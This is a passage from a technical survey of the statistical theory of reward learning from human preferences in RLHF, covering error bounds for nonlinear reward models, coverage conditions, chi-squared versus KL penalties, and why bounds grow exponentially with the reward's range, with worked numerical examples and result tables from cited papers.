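Computing κ at θ₀ is impossible because θ₀ is unknown, so Theorem 2 uses the gradient covariance at θ̂. The quadratic inequality keeps its form, with the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix replacing κ, but the noise needs a different bound. In Theorem 1, the noise and the matrix that rescales it involve the same gradients, so each direction contributes at most 1/n. This no longer holds with the matrix at θ̂, so the proof bounds each coordinate of the noise gradient separately to show that its Euclidean norm is at most b1 √(8p log(2p/δ)/n).

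That estimate is loose. The noise gradient is an average of n independent vectors with mean zero, and its root-mean-square length is at most b1/√n. For p = 84 and δ = 0.05, the printed bound is at least 74 times as large. A concentration inequality for vectors would remove the factor √p.

Theorem 2 suggests choosing comparisons that raise the smallest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance at the current parameters. Chen and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It picks new pairs from a pool of candidates to make this eigenvalue as large as possible, then refits the reward, accepting only parameters for which the eigenvalue is above a target. They suggest setting the target to half the eigenvalue's current value. Trying every subset of the pool would take too much computation, so they propose adding pairs greedily.

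The algorithm was tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that must learn to run. The simulator's reward function generated all 10,000 preferences, so no people were involved. The reward model had 84 parameters. It was trained on 100 comparisons, and then 50 more were added, chosen either at random or by the algorithm.

| Training data | Accuracy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
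| 100 comparisons | 73.39% | 0.567 | 0.662 |
| 50 more, random | 77.43% | 0.679 | 0.735 |
| 50 more, chosen | 96.43% | 0.991 | 0.993 |

Accuracy is the share of the 10,000 preferences that the model predicts correctly, and the correlations are with the true reward. Training on the third model also produced a policy closer to the one trained on the true reward than training on the second model did.

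This is a large gain from 50 comparisons, and it supports the selection rule on this task, but it doesn't test the theorem. With 84 parameters and 150 comparisons, the bound on u in Theorem 2 is above 110, while u cannot exceed 4 if b1 and B are both 1. The table also measures predictions rather than parameter errors. The algorithm changes both the refitting step and the choice of pairs, so the comparison with random sampling doesn't show how much each contributed. Random sampling is also a weak baseline. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes ensembles and dropout as the usual ways to choose comparisons for neural reward models, and the experiment includes neither.

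### Why networks break the conditions

One example is a network with one hidden unit, r = a tanh(wx), where the number x describes the response and θ = (a, w). Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of both weights leaves the reward unchanged, as in the two-weight example. The vectors θ and −θ also have the same length, so a ball around zero contains both or neither. If θ̂ maximises the likelihood, so does −θ̂, and for large n only one of them can be near θ₀.

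Theorem 1 applies to any maximiser, so if all its conditions held for large n, both θ̂ and −θ̂ would be close to θ₀. This is possible only if θ₀ is zero, where κ is also zero. This network therefore cannot have both a positive κ and a small enough ball. The problem does not show up in Theorem 2 either. The gradients at −θ̂ are those at θ̂ with the sign reversed, so the gradient covariance is the same at both, and its smallest eigenvalue may be well above zero even at the maximiser with the wrong sign.

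The signs in a layer of m tanh units can be changed in 2^m ways, and the units reordered in m! ways, without changing the network's output. Ten units therefore have 3.7 billion equivalent parameter settings. An analyst can remove these duplicates by convention, for example by requiring the outgoing weights to be positive and in order of size.

The eigenvalue κ can still be zero under such a convention. The derivative of a tanh(wx) with respect to w is ax/cosh²(wx), which is zero for every x when a = 0. A hidden unit with no outgoing weight doesn't affect the reward, so comparisons provide no information about its incoming weight. When a is small but not zero, κ is at most proportional to a². For example, suppose that w = 1, half the comparisons are between x = 1 and x = 0, and the other half are between x = 2 and x = 0. Reducing a from 1 to 0.1 then lowers κ from 0.027 to 0.0003 and, with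 the other constants unchanged, makes the ball that Theorem 1 allows about 870 times smaller.

Statisticians call a model singular if its information matrix, here the expected Hessian at the truth, loses rank at some parameter values. The classical rate fails at those values. If the true reward is zero everywhere, then a = 0 with any w is correct, and so is w = 0 with any a. The data determine the reward to within about 1/√n, so the estimated product aw is about that size. Even the pair (a, w) closest to the origin with that product has length of order n^(−1/4), and halving that length takes 16 times as many comparisons. The refitting rule of Chen and colleagues makes this case worse, because the information matrix has a zero eigenvalue at a = 0 and any positive eigenvalue target therefore excludes the correct answer.

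In the networks behind language models, the eigenvalue is zero at every parameter setting. An attention layer computes products of query and key vectors, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights doesn't change the output. The same is true for any nonzero factor, so the equivalent settings form a continuous line, and the reward's derivative along this line is zero. No dataset makes κ positive if such a layer is trained. Low-rank adapters, a form of fine-tuning that stores each weight change as a product of two matrices, have the same flat direction. A frozen network with a linear head avoids the problem, but then the reward is linear again. Moving along the flat directions doesn't change the reward, so errors along them don't weaken a guarantee about predictions.

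### Confidence intervals for a nonlinear model

If developers knew how the parameter error is distributed, they could check whether an estimated difference in reward between two responses is more than noise. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive such a distribution for a model that is only mildly nonlinear. The reward is linear in fixed features, but the model multiplies each reward difference by a factor that describes how reliably the annotator follows the reward. This factor depends on the annotator's characteristics and is negative when the annotator tends to choose the worse response.

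Both the reward weights and the annotator weights are unknown. The loss is convex in either set with the other fixed, but it need not be convex in both together, so Liu and colleagues update the two sets in turn by gradient descent. They prove that the estimates approach the true values, and obtain confidence intervals for reward differences. They also use these intervals to choose the response with the highest lower confidence limit from N samples, and prove that the reward lost by using this rule falls like 1/√n.

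The conditions closely match those above. The covariance matrix for each set of weights must have a positive smallest eigenvalue, and the interaction between the two sets must be weak. Gradient descent must also start within a fixed distance of the true parameters. This requirement replaces the small ball, and data alone cannot confirm that it is met.

The model also needs a fixed scale, because doubling the reward weights and halving the annotator factor leaves every probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues fix the scale by setting the coefficient of one term in the annotator factor to 1. This is not enough if that term is a constant and the adjustable part also contains a constant. The adjustable part can then undo the normalisation, and the data again determine only the product of the weights and the factor. The assumption of weak interaction has to exclude such cases.

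*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reduces the number of uncertain parameters in neural reward models. It avoids training several independent models by tracking uncertainty in a low-dimensional subspace of the parameters with Bayesian filtering, which updates the estimate and its uncertainty as data arrive. The paper cites growing evidence that networks often need far fewer free parameters than they contain. When the subspace has fewer dimensions than there are comparisons, the gradient covariance within it can have full rank, provided that every direction in the subspace changes some reward difference. But realizability becomes a stronger assumption, because the subspace must contain parameters that reproduce the true reward.

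## What can be guaranteed without recovering the parameters?

Policy training uses only the rewards that a model computes, so the learned weights don't have to be close to the true ones. If we measure error in predicted reward differences rather than in weights, the two solutions of the two-weight example count as the same. Reordering hidden units or rescaling query and key weights no longer counts as error either.

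Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove a guarantee of this kind in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They study preferences between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A response to a prompt is a trajectory with a single action. Their theorem treats the reward class as a set of functions, without reference to parameters.

### Conditions without derivatives

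The reward class must contain the true reward r₀ (realizability), and every reward in it must stay between −b₀ and b₀ for a fixed b₀. The rewards need not be differentiable, so ReLU networks qualify. The smallest eigenvalue κ of the gradient covariance may be zero.

The guarantee also depends on the size of the class, which Zhan and colleagues measure by the bracketing number when the class is infinite. A bracket consists of a lower and an upper function, each of which gives a value to both possible choices for every pair of responses. It has width t if, for every pair, the gaps between the upper and lower values for the two choices add up to at most t. A reward lies in the bracket if its choice probabilities always lie between the two functions. The bracketing number N(t) is the smallest number of brackets of width t that together contain every reward in the class.

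For a class with p parameters, we can build brackets from a covering. Suppose a finite list of rewards approximates every member of the class to within t. The reward differences are then accurate to within 2t, and the choice probabilities to within t/2, because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4. Moving each listed probability up and down by t/2 gives a bracket of width 2t. The covering described earlier needs at most (1 + 2Bb1/t)^p rewards, so log N(2t) is at most p log(1 + 2Bb1/t). This bound grows only logarithmically with the gradient bound b1 and doesn't depend on the Hessian bound b2.

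### From the likelihood to reward differences

The method first computes the MLE, then keeps every reward whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the maximum. This set must contain the true reward and exclude rewards that predict people's choices badly.

Both facts have short proofs when the class contains a finite number N of rewards. Let k = log(2N/δ). For each reward r in the class, we divide the probability that r assigns to an observed choice by the probability that r₀ assigns to it. This ratio has expected value 1, because weighting each choice by its true probability cancels the denominator and leaves the probabilities under r, which sum to 1. The choices are independent, so the product of all n ratios also has expected value 1. By Markov's inequality, this product exceeds 2N/δ with probability at most δ/(2N). Adding these probabilities over the N rewards shows that, with probability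 at least 1 − δ/2, no reward has a log-likelihood more than k above that of r₀. When this holds, the set with ζ = k contains the true reward.

For an infinite class, Zhan and colleagues apply the same argument to the upper functions of brackets of width 1/n. Each upper function's values over the two choices sum to at most 1 + 1/n, so the expected product is at most (1 + 1/n)^n, which is less than e. The bound for the infinite class is therefore only a constant larger than the bound for a finite class with N(1/n) members.

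To show that bad predictors drop out of the set, take the square root of each ratio. Its expected value is 1 − h², where h² is the squared Hellinger distance between the choice probabilities under r and r₀, averaged over pairs. The product of n square roots has expected value at most exp(−n h²), so a reward with wrong probabilities loses likelihood exponentially fast. A second use of Markov's inequality gives, for all rewards in the class at once and with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

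n h² ≤ k + ½ (log-likelihood of r₀ − log-likelihood of r).

For any reward in the set, the difference in parentheses is at most k, because the log-likelihood of r₀ cannot exceed the maximum. With two outcomes, the squared error in a choice probability is at most 2h². The average squared error over pairs is therefore at most 3k/n for every reward in the set, and at most 2k/n for the MLE. If training stops with an average loss ε above the minimum, the MLE bound increases by ε.

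Within the allowed range, the sigmoid's slope is at least gamma, so an error of Δ in a reward difference changes the choice probability by at least gamma |Δ|. Dividing the bound on the mean squared error in probabilities by gamma² then shows that the mean squared error in reward differences is at most 3k/(gamma² n).

For example, k is 10.6 with 1,000 candidate rewards, 100,000 comparisons, b0 = 1 and δ = 0.05. The typical error is then at most 1.8 percentage points in a choice probability and at most 0.17 in a reward difference.

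### Why coverage of one good policy is enough

These errors are averages over the pairs that people compared, and a policy may favour other responses. The concentrability coefficient of Zhan and colleagues measures how much larger the error can become for a given target policy. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes it out for prompts and responses. Fix a reference distribution ν of responses. For each reward r in the class, calculate two numbers:

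- the average amount by which r underestimates the reward difference between a response from the target policy and a response from ν;
- the root-mean-square error of r in reward differences on the compared pairs.

For a target policy π, the coefficient C_π is the largest ratio of the first number to the second over the class, or zero if no ratio is positive. As in the linear case, ν is needed because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward.

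The method again picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, which is now its average reward minus that of ν under the least favourable reward in the set. Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss relative to π ≤ (C_π/gamma) √[ c log(N(1/n)/δ) / n ],

where c is a universal constant. For a finite class, the steps above give the same bound with 3k under the root. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a coefficient of 2 limits the loss to 0.34.

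If r₀ is in the set, the loss is at most the amount by which pessimism undervalues π, as in the linear proof. A single reward in the set causes that undervaluation, so it is at most C_π times that reward's root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. The argument does not require coverage of the chosen policy.

A greedy policy has no such protection. Its loss can come from underestimating the target or from overestimating the policy it picks. That policy depends on the errors in the data, so a general bound has to assume that the data cover every policy the learner might pick.

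The coefficient depends on the reward class as well as the data. In the four-response example, where ν always gives a3, the coefficient for a4 is about 1 if rewards are linear and infinite if the class contains every bounded function. The larger class includes a function that is wrong only about a4, which nobody compared.

When ν is the distribution of the second response in each pair, the coefficient is at most √w, where w is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability as the first response in a pair. This bound is often too large to be useful for long texts. If the target policy makes every token of a 100-token response 10% more likely than the data policy does, w is at least 1.1^100, or about 13,800, so the bound is at least 117. The coefficient can be much smaller for a restricted reward class, but calculating it requires knowing the true reward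 and searching the whole class.

If the target is ν, the coefficient is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as ν whenever r₀ is in the set. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend setting ν to the data distribution.

Finding the pessimistic policy is computationally hard in general. A proposed alternative replaces the set of candidate rewards with a penalty on rewards that have low likelihood, then alternates gradient steps for the policy and an adversarial reward network. This is feasible, but the theorem doesn't cover the resulting policy.

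### What no method can avoid

Theorem 3 of Zhan and colleagues shows that coverage limits what any method can guarantee. For any bound w > 1 on the probability ratio, every method's worst-case expected loss is at least a constant times the smaller of w − 1 and √((w − 1)/n).

For w of at least 2, the proof uses two responses. One makes up a share 1/w of the data, and its reward is either x above or x below that of the other. Only comparisons between the two are informative, and these are at most a share 2/w of all pairs. When x is about √(w/n), the data are not enough to tell the two cases apart reliably, so any policy loses a fixed fraction of x in at least one of them. The upper bound depends on w and n in nearly the same way. But the lower bound contains neither the size of the class nor gamma, so it doesn't show that the upper bound has to depend on them.

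Theorem 2 concerns tasks with two or more steps, where covering each step individually is not enough to guarantee a good policy if people judge only the whole sequence. Suppose an assistant chooses A or B twice, and either A or B earns 1 each time it is chosen while the other earns nothing. The data contain only the sequences AB and BA, so both options appear at both steps. Both sequences earn 1 whichever option is good, so people choose between them at random, and no number of comparisons reveals the good option. The best policy earns 2 in either case. Any policy's values in the two cases add up to 2, so it falls at least 1 short of the best in one of them.

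### Counting the weights of a network

A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, so every network architecture defines a finite class. A network with one million 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16,000,000) settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 11.1 million. The table shows the finite-class bound for the MLE, 2k/n with δ = 0.05, on the mean squared error in choice probabilities.

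| Reward class | Log of class size | Bound at 100,000 comparisons | Comparisons for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates | 6.9 | 0.0002 | 2,100 |
| 4,096 weights | 45,000 | 0.91 | 9.1 million |
| 1 million weights | 11.1 million | 222 | 2.2 billion |
| 7 billion weights | 78 billion | 1.6 million | 16 trillion |

The squared error of a predicted probability cannot exceed 1, and always predicting 50% keeps it at or below 0.25. For the million-weight network, the bound is therefore informative only above about 89 million comparisons. The guarantee for the policy is weaker still, because it divides the bound by gamma² and must also account for coverage.

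Bracketing numbers don't help much here, because brackets of width 1/n add about log n per weight, which is 11.5 at 100,000 comparisons, while each 16-bit weight adds 11.1 to the log class size. Removing duplicate settings also helps little. A hidden layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 tanh units has a million incoming weights, and the sign changes and reorderings that rule out a parameter guarantee reduce its log class size by only about 6,600, or 0.06%.

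In the table, the bound is uninformative even for a linear head with 4,096 weights. The linear analysis by Zhu and colleagues gives a sharper bound because each weight adds about 1 to the numerator instead of 11. Zhan and colleagues match the linear sample size only up to logarithmic factors.

Norm-based measures of complexity depend on the size of the weights, not their number. Suppose a linear reward has features of length at most L and weights in a ball of radius B. By a standard argument using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, the expected loss of the MLE exceeds the minimum by at most 4BL/√n on average, however many features there are. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean squared error in choice probabilities is at most half of this. With BL = 1 and 100,000 comparisons, that bound is 0.0063, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of at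 most about 8 percentage points. The bound is the same with a million weights, where the counting bound is 222. But it falls more slowly as n grows, like 1/√n rather than 1/n.

For deep networks, bounds of this type contain the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, along with other factors. Ten layers with norm 2 give a product of 1,024, which would raise 0.0063 to about 6.5. Offsetting that increase would take about a million times as many comparisons. These bounds are therefore useful for a large network only if the product of its norms stays small.

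### Penalties and the coverage they require

To see which penalty on distance from a reference policy gives a guarantee similar to that of pessimism, suppose that the reference policy π_ref generated both responses in each pair. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in reward differences on such pairs. For any policy π, let M(π) be the average ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, taken over responses drawn from π, so M(π_ref) = 1.

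An average over π equals an average over π_ref weighted by the probability ratio π/π_ref. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the learned reward's estimate of π's advantage over π_ref is therefore at most ε√M(π). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) bases its method on this bound. M(π) is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, up to scale and a constant, so a chi-squared penalty measures how large this error can be.

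Suppose the learner maximises the estimated reward minus βM(π). Compared with a target policy π₁, the chosen policy π₂ loses at most

ε√M(π₁) + βM(π₁) + ε√M(π₂) − βM(π₂).

The last two terms together never exceed ε²/(4β), however far π₂ moves from the reference. Choosing β to minimize the whole bound gives 2ε√M(π₁). For rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.02 and M(π₁) = 4, the loss is at most 0.08. Without the penalty, if some policy in the class has M = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 × (2 + 100) = 2.04, which is larger than any possible loss.

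A KL penalty doesn't control M in this way, because KL contains only the logarithm of the probability ratio. A policy can give one response a probability of 10%, about 22,000 times its reference probability, and have an M of about 2,200 while its KL divergence from the reference stays below 1. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) also point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the ratio can grow exponentially with KL. They therefore assume a limit on the ratio for every policy within a given KL distance of the reference.

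Song and colleagues prove that this local coverage is enough for RLHF that samples from the current policy during training, and that DPO requires global coverage, meaning a limit on the ratio for all policies. The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over the policy's own responses, so a learner has to sample from the policy to measure it. DPO trains only on stored responses and can put probability on responses far outside the data. With partial coverage, the KL divergence between its policy and the reference can be infinite.

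Huang and colleagues implement the chi-squared penalty with a small change to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to a chi-squared and a KL penalty with the same weight β. They also clip the resulting reward differences. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the combined penalty raises a response's probability by a factor of at most about 11, up to constants. Under the KL penalty alone, the factor can be exp(10), or about 22,000.

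An example with four responses illustrates the difference. The reference policy chooses a0 with probability 1/2, a1 and a2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and a3 otherwise. The reward is 0.5 for a0, 1 for either a1 or a2, and 0 for the other two responses. About 14% of datasets contain neither a1 nor a2, so both candidate rewards fit them equally well and the MLE may pick the wrong one. A good method should still do about as well as a0, which the data cover. The table shows the calculation for n = 10,000 when a1 is the good response but the learned reward favours a2.

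| Penalty | β | Probability of a2 | Loss compared with a0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.50 |
| KL | 0.054 | 50% | 0.25 |
| KL | 0.109 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.001 |

The third row shows that a suitable weight brings KL's loss down to about 1/√n, so this example alone doesn't rule out KL. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β. They also show that a related proposal, which adds a supervised loss on reference responses to DPO, fails unless the policy class meets a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy.

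The main theorem for χPO bounds its loss by a constant times √(M(π₁) log(P/δ)/n), where P is the number of policies in the class and the constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The class must contain the best policy under the combined penalty, an assumption that serves the same purpose as realizability of the reward. Reaching this rate also requires adapting β to M(π₁), which the learner doesn't know. Otherwise, the factor √M(π₁) becomes M(π₁). Because log P grows with the number of weights, the bound is again vacuous at 100,000 comparisons for a policy with a million 16-bit weights, even if coverage is perfect.

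### Generalisation under reward shift

The chi-squared factor also appears in bounds for a policy after training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between the score a policy gets in evaluation and its true value, KL penalty included. The gap has three parts: sampling error from finitely many prompts and responses, error from using the reward model on a new distribution, and error from clipping the log probability ratios in the KL penalty.

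The reward part is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution times √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's distribution from the training distribution. Tang and colleagues split this factor into one for new prompts and one for new responses. If the training error is 0.05 and the two factors are 1.5 and 4, the bound is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers could lower the bound by collecting preferences on prompts and responses closer to those of the current policy.

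The result applies to any reward model, linear or not, because it takes the training error as given. It therefore doesn't establish how many comparisons are needed to make that error small. The n in the bound is the number of evaluation prompts. The training error is also measured on the rewards themselves rather than on reward differences, so even unlimited preference data could leave it large unless another condition fixes the level of the reward for each prompt.

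A low clipping threshold reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, and more evaluation data cannot remove that change. The share of clipped responses that makes the bound smallest depends on the evaluation budget. With 10,000 prompts, one response per prompt and δ = 0.05, it is about 6%.

Tang and colleagues also cover the case where developers choose a policy after seeing the evaluation results. Their PAC-Bayes bound depends on the KL divergence between the distribution over policies after the choice and a distribution fixed beforehand, rather than on the number of possible policies. Choosing among 20 saved checkpoints adds at most log 20, about 3, to a numerator in the sampling error, regardless of how many weights each checkpoint has. This applies only if the developers fixed the list of checkpoints before drawing the evaluation sample.

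## Why do the bounds grow exponentially with the range of the reward?

The bounds for linear rewards and for general reward classes both divide by gamma², where gamma is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the allowed reward differences. Gamma shrinks exponentially as the largest allowed difference, R = 2 b0, grows. When two responses are very unequal, people almost always choose the same one, so their choices show which response is better but hardly anything about how much better it is.

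### How much one comparison reveals

At a reward gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. If the better response wins 1,000 times in a row, the gap could as easily be 20 as 10, and even a gap of 8 produces such a run 72% of the time.

The Fisher information in one comparison is the expected curvature of the loss at the true reward gap between the two responses. It equals the slope of the sigmoid at that gap, so any unbiased estimate of the gap from n comparisons has a standard error of at least 1/√(n × slope).

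| Reward gap | Better response wins | Slope of the sigmoid | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 | 1/gamma² if this is the largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 | 485 million |

Rescaling the rewards doesn't avoid the exponential growth, because the Bradley-Terry model describes choices with logistic noise of scale 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows. A reward gap of 10 is therefore ten times the noise scale. Confining rewards to the interval from 0 to 1 means assuming that no response is preferred over another more than 73% of the time. Wu and colleagues make this assumption for their Bradley-Terry results, which keeps 1/gamma at 5.1 or less.

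### What the problem forces and what the proofs add

One of the two factors of 1/gamma is looser than necessary. The linear proof divides the noise by the curvature, and it allows the curvature to be as low as gamma while treating the noise as always large. But the variance of a label equals the slope of the sigmoid, which also sets the curvature, so both are small when a choice is nearly certain.

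The same improvement is possible for a general reward class. The earlier argument converted the squared Hellinger distance into an error in choice probabilities before dividing by gamma², but we can skip that conversion. If we represent a choice probability P by the angle arcsin √P, the angle changes by at least √gamma/2 per unit of reward difference, and the squared Hellinger distance is 1 minus the cosine of the difference in angles. An error of Δ in a reward difference therefore produces a squared distance of at least gamma Δ²/π². For the MLE, the mean squared error in reward differences is then at most π²k/(gamma n) instead of 2k/(gamma² n), where k is the log of the class size plus a confidence term. With 1,000 candidate rewards, 100,000 comparisons and R = 10, the bound on the typical error falls from 321 to 4.8. The old bound was uninformative because no error can exceed 20, and the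 new one is still weak.

The remaining factor comes from applying the worst pair's slope to every pair instead of averaging over the pairs in the data. Suppose the reward is θx, the true θ is 1, and x differs by 1 in half the pairs and by 10 in the other half. The average information about θ per comparison is 0.10, nearly all of it from the pairs with the small gap. Replacing every slope with gamma, the smallest slope, gives only 0.0023, which is 44 times less.

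Some data make exponential growth unavoidable. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three responses, a0, a1 and a2, whose rewards are 0, 10 and 8 when R = 10. If people compare a1 and a2 only with a0, both win nearly always. In 3,000 comparisons each, a2 loses once on average and a1 loses 0.14 times, so it takes many thousands of comparisons to learn which is better. When people compare a1 with a2 directly, the response that wins most of nine comparisons is the better one more than 99% of the time.

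Predictions based on comparisons with a weak third response are also fragile, a problem that *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) studies. If two responses each beat a third 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of beating the other. If one of those win rates falls to 98%, that response's predicted chance of beating the other drops to 33%.

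Researchers had already separated these effects for logistic bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a success or a failure whose probability is the sigmoid of a linear score. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) uses self-concordance, which means that the slope of the sigmoid changes by at most a factor of e when the score changes by 1. The slope therefore cannot fall sharply near the true score. With d features and T rounds, the paper's better algorithm has a total loss of order d√T + d²/gamma, ignoring logarithms. The exponential factor, 1/gamma, no longer multiplies the leading term, but for d = 10 and 1/gamma = 22,000, the second term is larger for about the first 49 billion rounds.

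*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) proves upper and lower bounds that get smaller as the sigmoid gets flatter. This result doesn't carry over to RLHF because it measures loss in success probability, which a wrong score barely changes where the sigmoid is flat. RLHF theory measures loss in the reward itself. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (Mason, Jun and Jain, 2022) is more relevant to RLHF. It shows that, for some problems, well-chosen warm-up actions reduce the dependence of the smaller term from 1/gamma to log²(1/gamma).

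### Exploration against a stronger opponent

In online RLHF, developers collect new comparisons during training and can choose which responses to compare. Several methods compare the current policy's response with one from the reference policy. Once the current policy is clearly better than the reference, its response wins almost every time, so the labels no longer show how to improve the policy.

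Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, solve this by replacing the opponent during training. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who proved the tighter parameter bound.) Their inner algorithm, POPO, keeps the opponent fixed for T rounds. In each round it collects one comparison between the current policy and the opponent, then refits the reward by maximising the log-likelihood plus a bonus. The bonus for a candidate reward is the win rate it predicts for its own best policy against the opponent. Earlier methods used the predicted reward instead. The full algorithm, SE-POPO, runs POPO about R times and uses the policy from each run as the next opponent.

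POPO controls the shortfall in win rate, which requires no division by the sigmoid's slope. A lemma then converts this into a shortfall in reward. If a response's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, its reward shortfall from the best response is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate against that opponent. Such a response wins at most 73% of the time, so if the best response wins more than 80%, their win rates differ by at least 1/20. The bound then holds because 20R times this difference is at least R, and no reward shortfall exceeds R. In the remaining cases, both responses' reward gaps to the opponent are small enough that the sigmoid is steep between them.

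If the opponent is much worse than the best response, a policy that nearly matches the best win rate must beat the opponent by a clear margin. Each run therefore gains about one unit of reward, and after about R runs the opponent is close enough to the best response for the lemma to apply. To come within ε of the best policy, SE-POPO needs on the order of

d R⁷ log(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons, up to further logarithms, where N is the number of rewards in the class. This settles an open question from Xie and colleagues, who had suspected that the exponential was unavoidable. The seventh power is still expensive. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is below exp(2R) once R exceeds about 6.6, but it is below exp(R) only once R exceeds about 21.5, where the worse response wins less than once in two billion comparisons.

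The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward and that choice probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. A linear reward doesn't generally satisfy the second assumption, because the sigmoid makes the probabilities nonlinear in the features. An appendix replaces d with a version of the eluder dimension, which measures how many comparisons a learner can see and still predict new ones badly. For the sigmoid of a linear score, the standard upper bound on that dimension contains the squared ratio of the sigmoid's largest slope to its smallest, so the exponential dependence on the reward's range may return. The paper doesn't calculate this dimension for any network.

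In the experiments, a reward model labelled responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds of training.

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1 | 2,358 |

The lead on held-out prompts is small, and the table has no error bars. The larger lead is on AlpacaEval, which Chen and colleagues also used to choose the strength of the bonus for both SE-POPO and XPO. Unlike the analysed version, the tested one draws both responses from the current policy, drops half of the bonus and sets the rest to zero in the last round. None of the experiments varies the range of the reward, so they don't test the claim about exponential growth.

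An ablation comes closer to the mechanism. In the second round of iterative DPO, drawing the second response from the current policy instead of the initial one left the win rate at 87% but raised the average reward from −4.09 to −3.35. (For the third round, the printed table has the rewards the other way round. This looks like a swap, since it contradicts both the text and the main results.)

### Lower bounds for particular methods

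Li and Yan prove that some earlier exploration methods, including VPO, need exponentially many rounds. VPO draws both responses from the current policy and gives a bonus to reward functions whose best policy looks good relative to a fixed calibration policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it in the same form. In the counterexample, a0 has reward 1, two other responses have reward 0, and the calibration policy mostly gives a0. If a0 is missing from the first comparison, the bonus pushes its estimated reward to the bottom of the range, and the next policy almost never tries it. With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 0.5 in every round from the second up to round exp(R/β)/2, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds.

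Drawing the second response from the reference policy fails in the example with rewards of 0, R and R − 2 if the reference policy nearly always gives the worst response. The number of wasted rounds can then reach exp(R)/2, although the proven loss is only 0.01 per round, with probability at least 1/64.

Both lower bounds apply only to the methods analyzed, and a different algorithm can avoid exponential growth in R. Li and Yan's algorithm compares the current policy with the previous one, and its total loss is polynomial in R and grows with T like T^((β+1)/(β+2)). At β = 1 the exponent is 2/3, compared with the usual 1/2. They conjecture that avoiding the exponential dependence on R requires faster growth in T. Their bound covers a fixed list of responses to a single prompt and grows with the length of the list, so it is of little use for the very large set of responses a language model can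 give.

Every learner does face a different exponential dependence, on 1/β. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites proofs that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to find the reward-maximising policy is exponential in 1/β. In these proofs, the starting policy almost never gives the better of two responses, so the difficulty comes from finding that response, not from the flat sigmoid. This dependence also applies to SE-POPO. Its win-rate bound contains β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference. If the reference gives the best response with probability exp(−1/β), this term is 1, the largest possible loss in win rate.

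### When a network can order every pair

All these results assume bounded rewards, but the standard loss doesn't bound them, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the usual form of the Bradley-Terry model has unbounded scores. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some reward in the class ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in every training pair. Doubling this reward doubles the gap between the two responses and lowers the loss on every pair, so if rewards in the class can be scaled up without limit, no finite reward maximises the likelihood.

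Flexible networks are likely to fit very large reward gaps because most pairs get only one label. If ten people judge a pair and seven choose a1, the best-fitting gap is log(7/3), or 0.85. If only one person judges it, the best-fitting gap is infinite, even when the true preference is 73% to 27%. A linear reward with p features usually can't fit every label, because the same weights apply to every pair. Cover showed that if n pairs are in general position and their labels are random, a linear reward can fit all the labels with probability 1/2 when n = 2p, and almost never when n is much larger. With 4,096 features, that threshold is 8,192 pairs, far below the 170,000 in the Anthropic dialogue dataset. A network with billions of trained parameters can often fit all 170,000 labels, including the mistaken ones.

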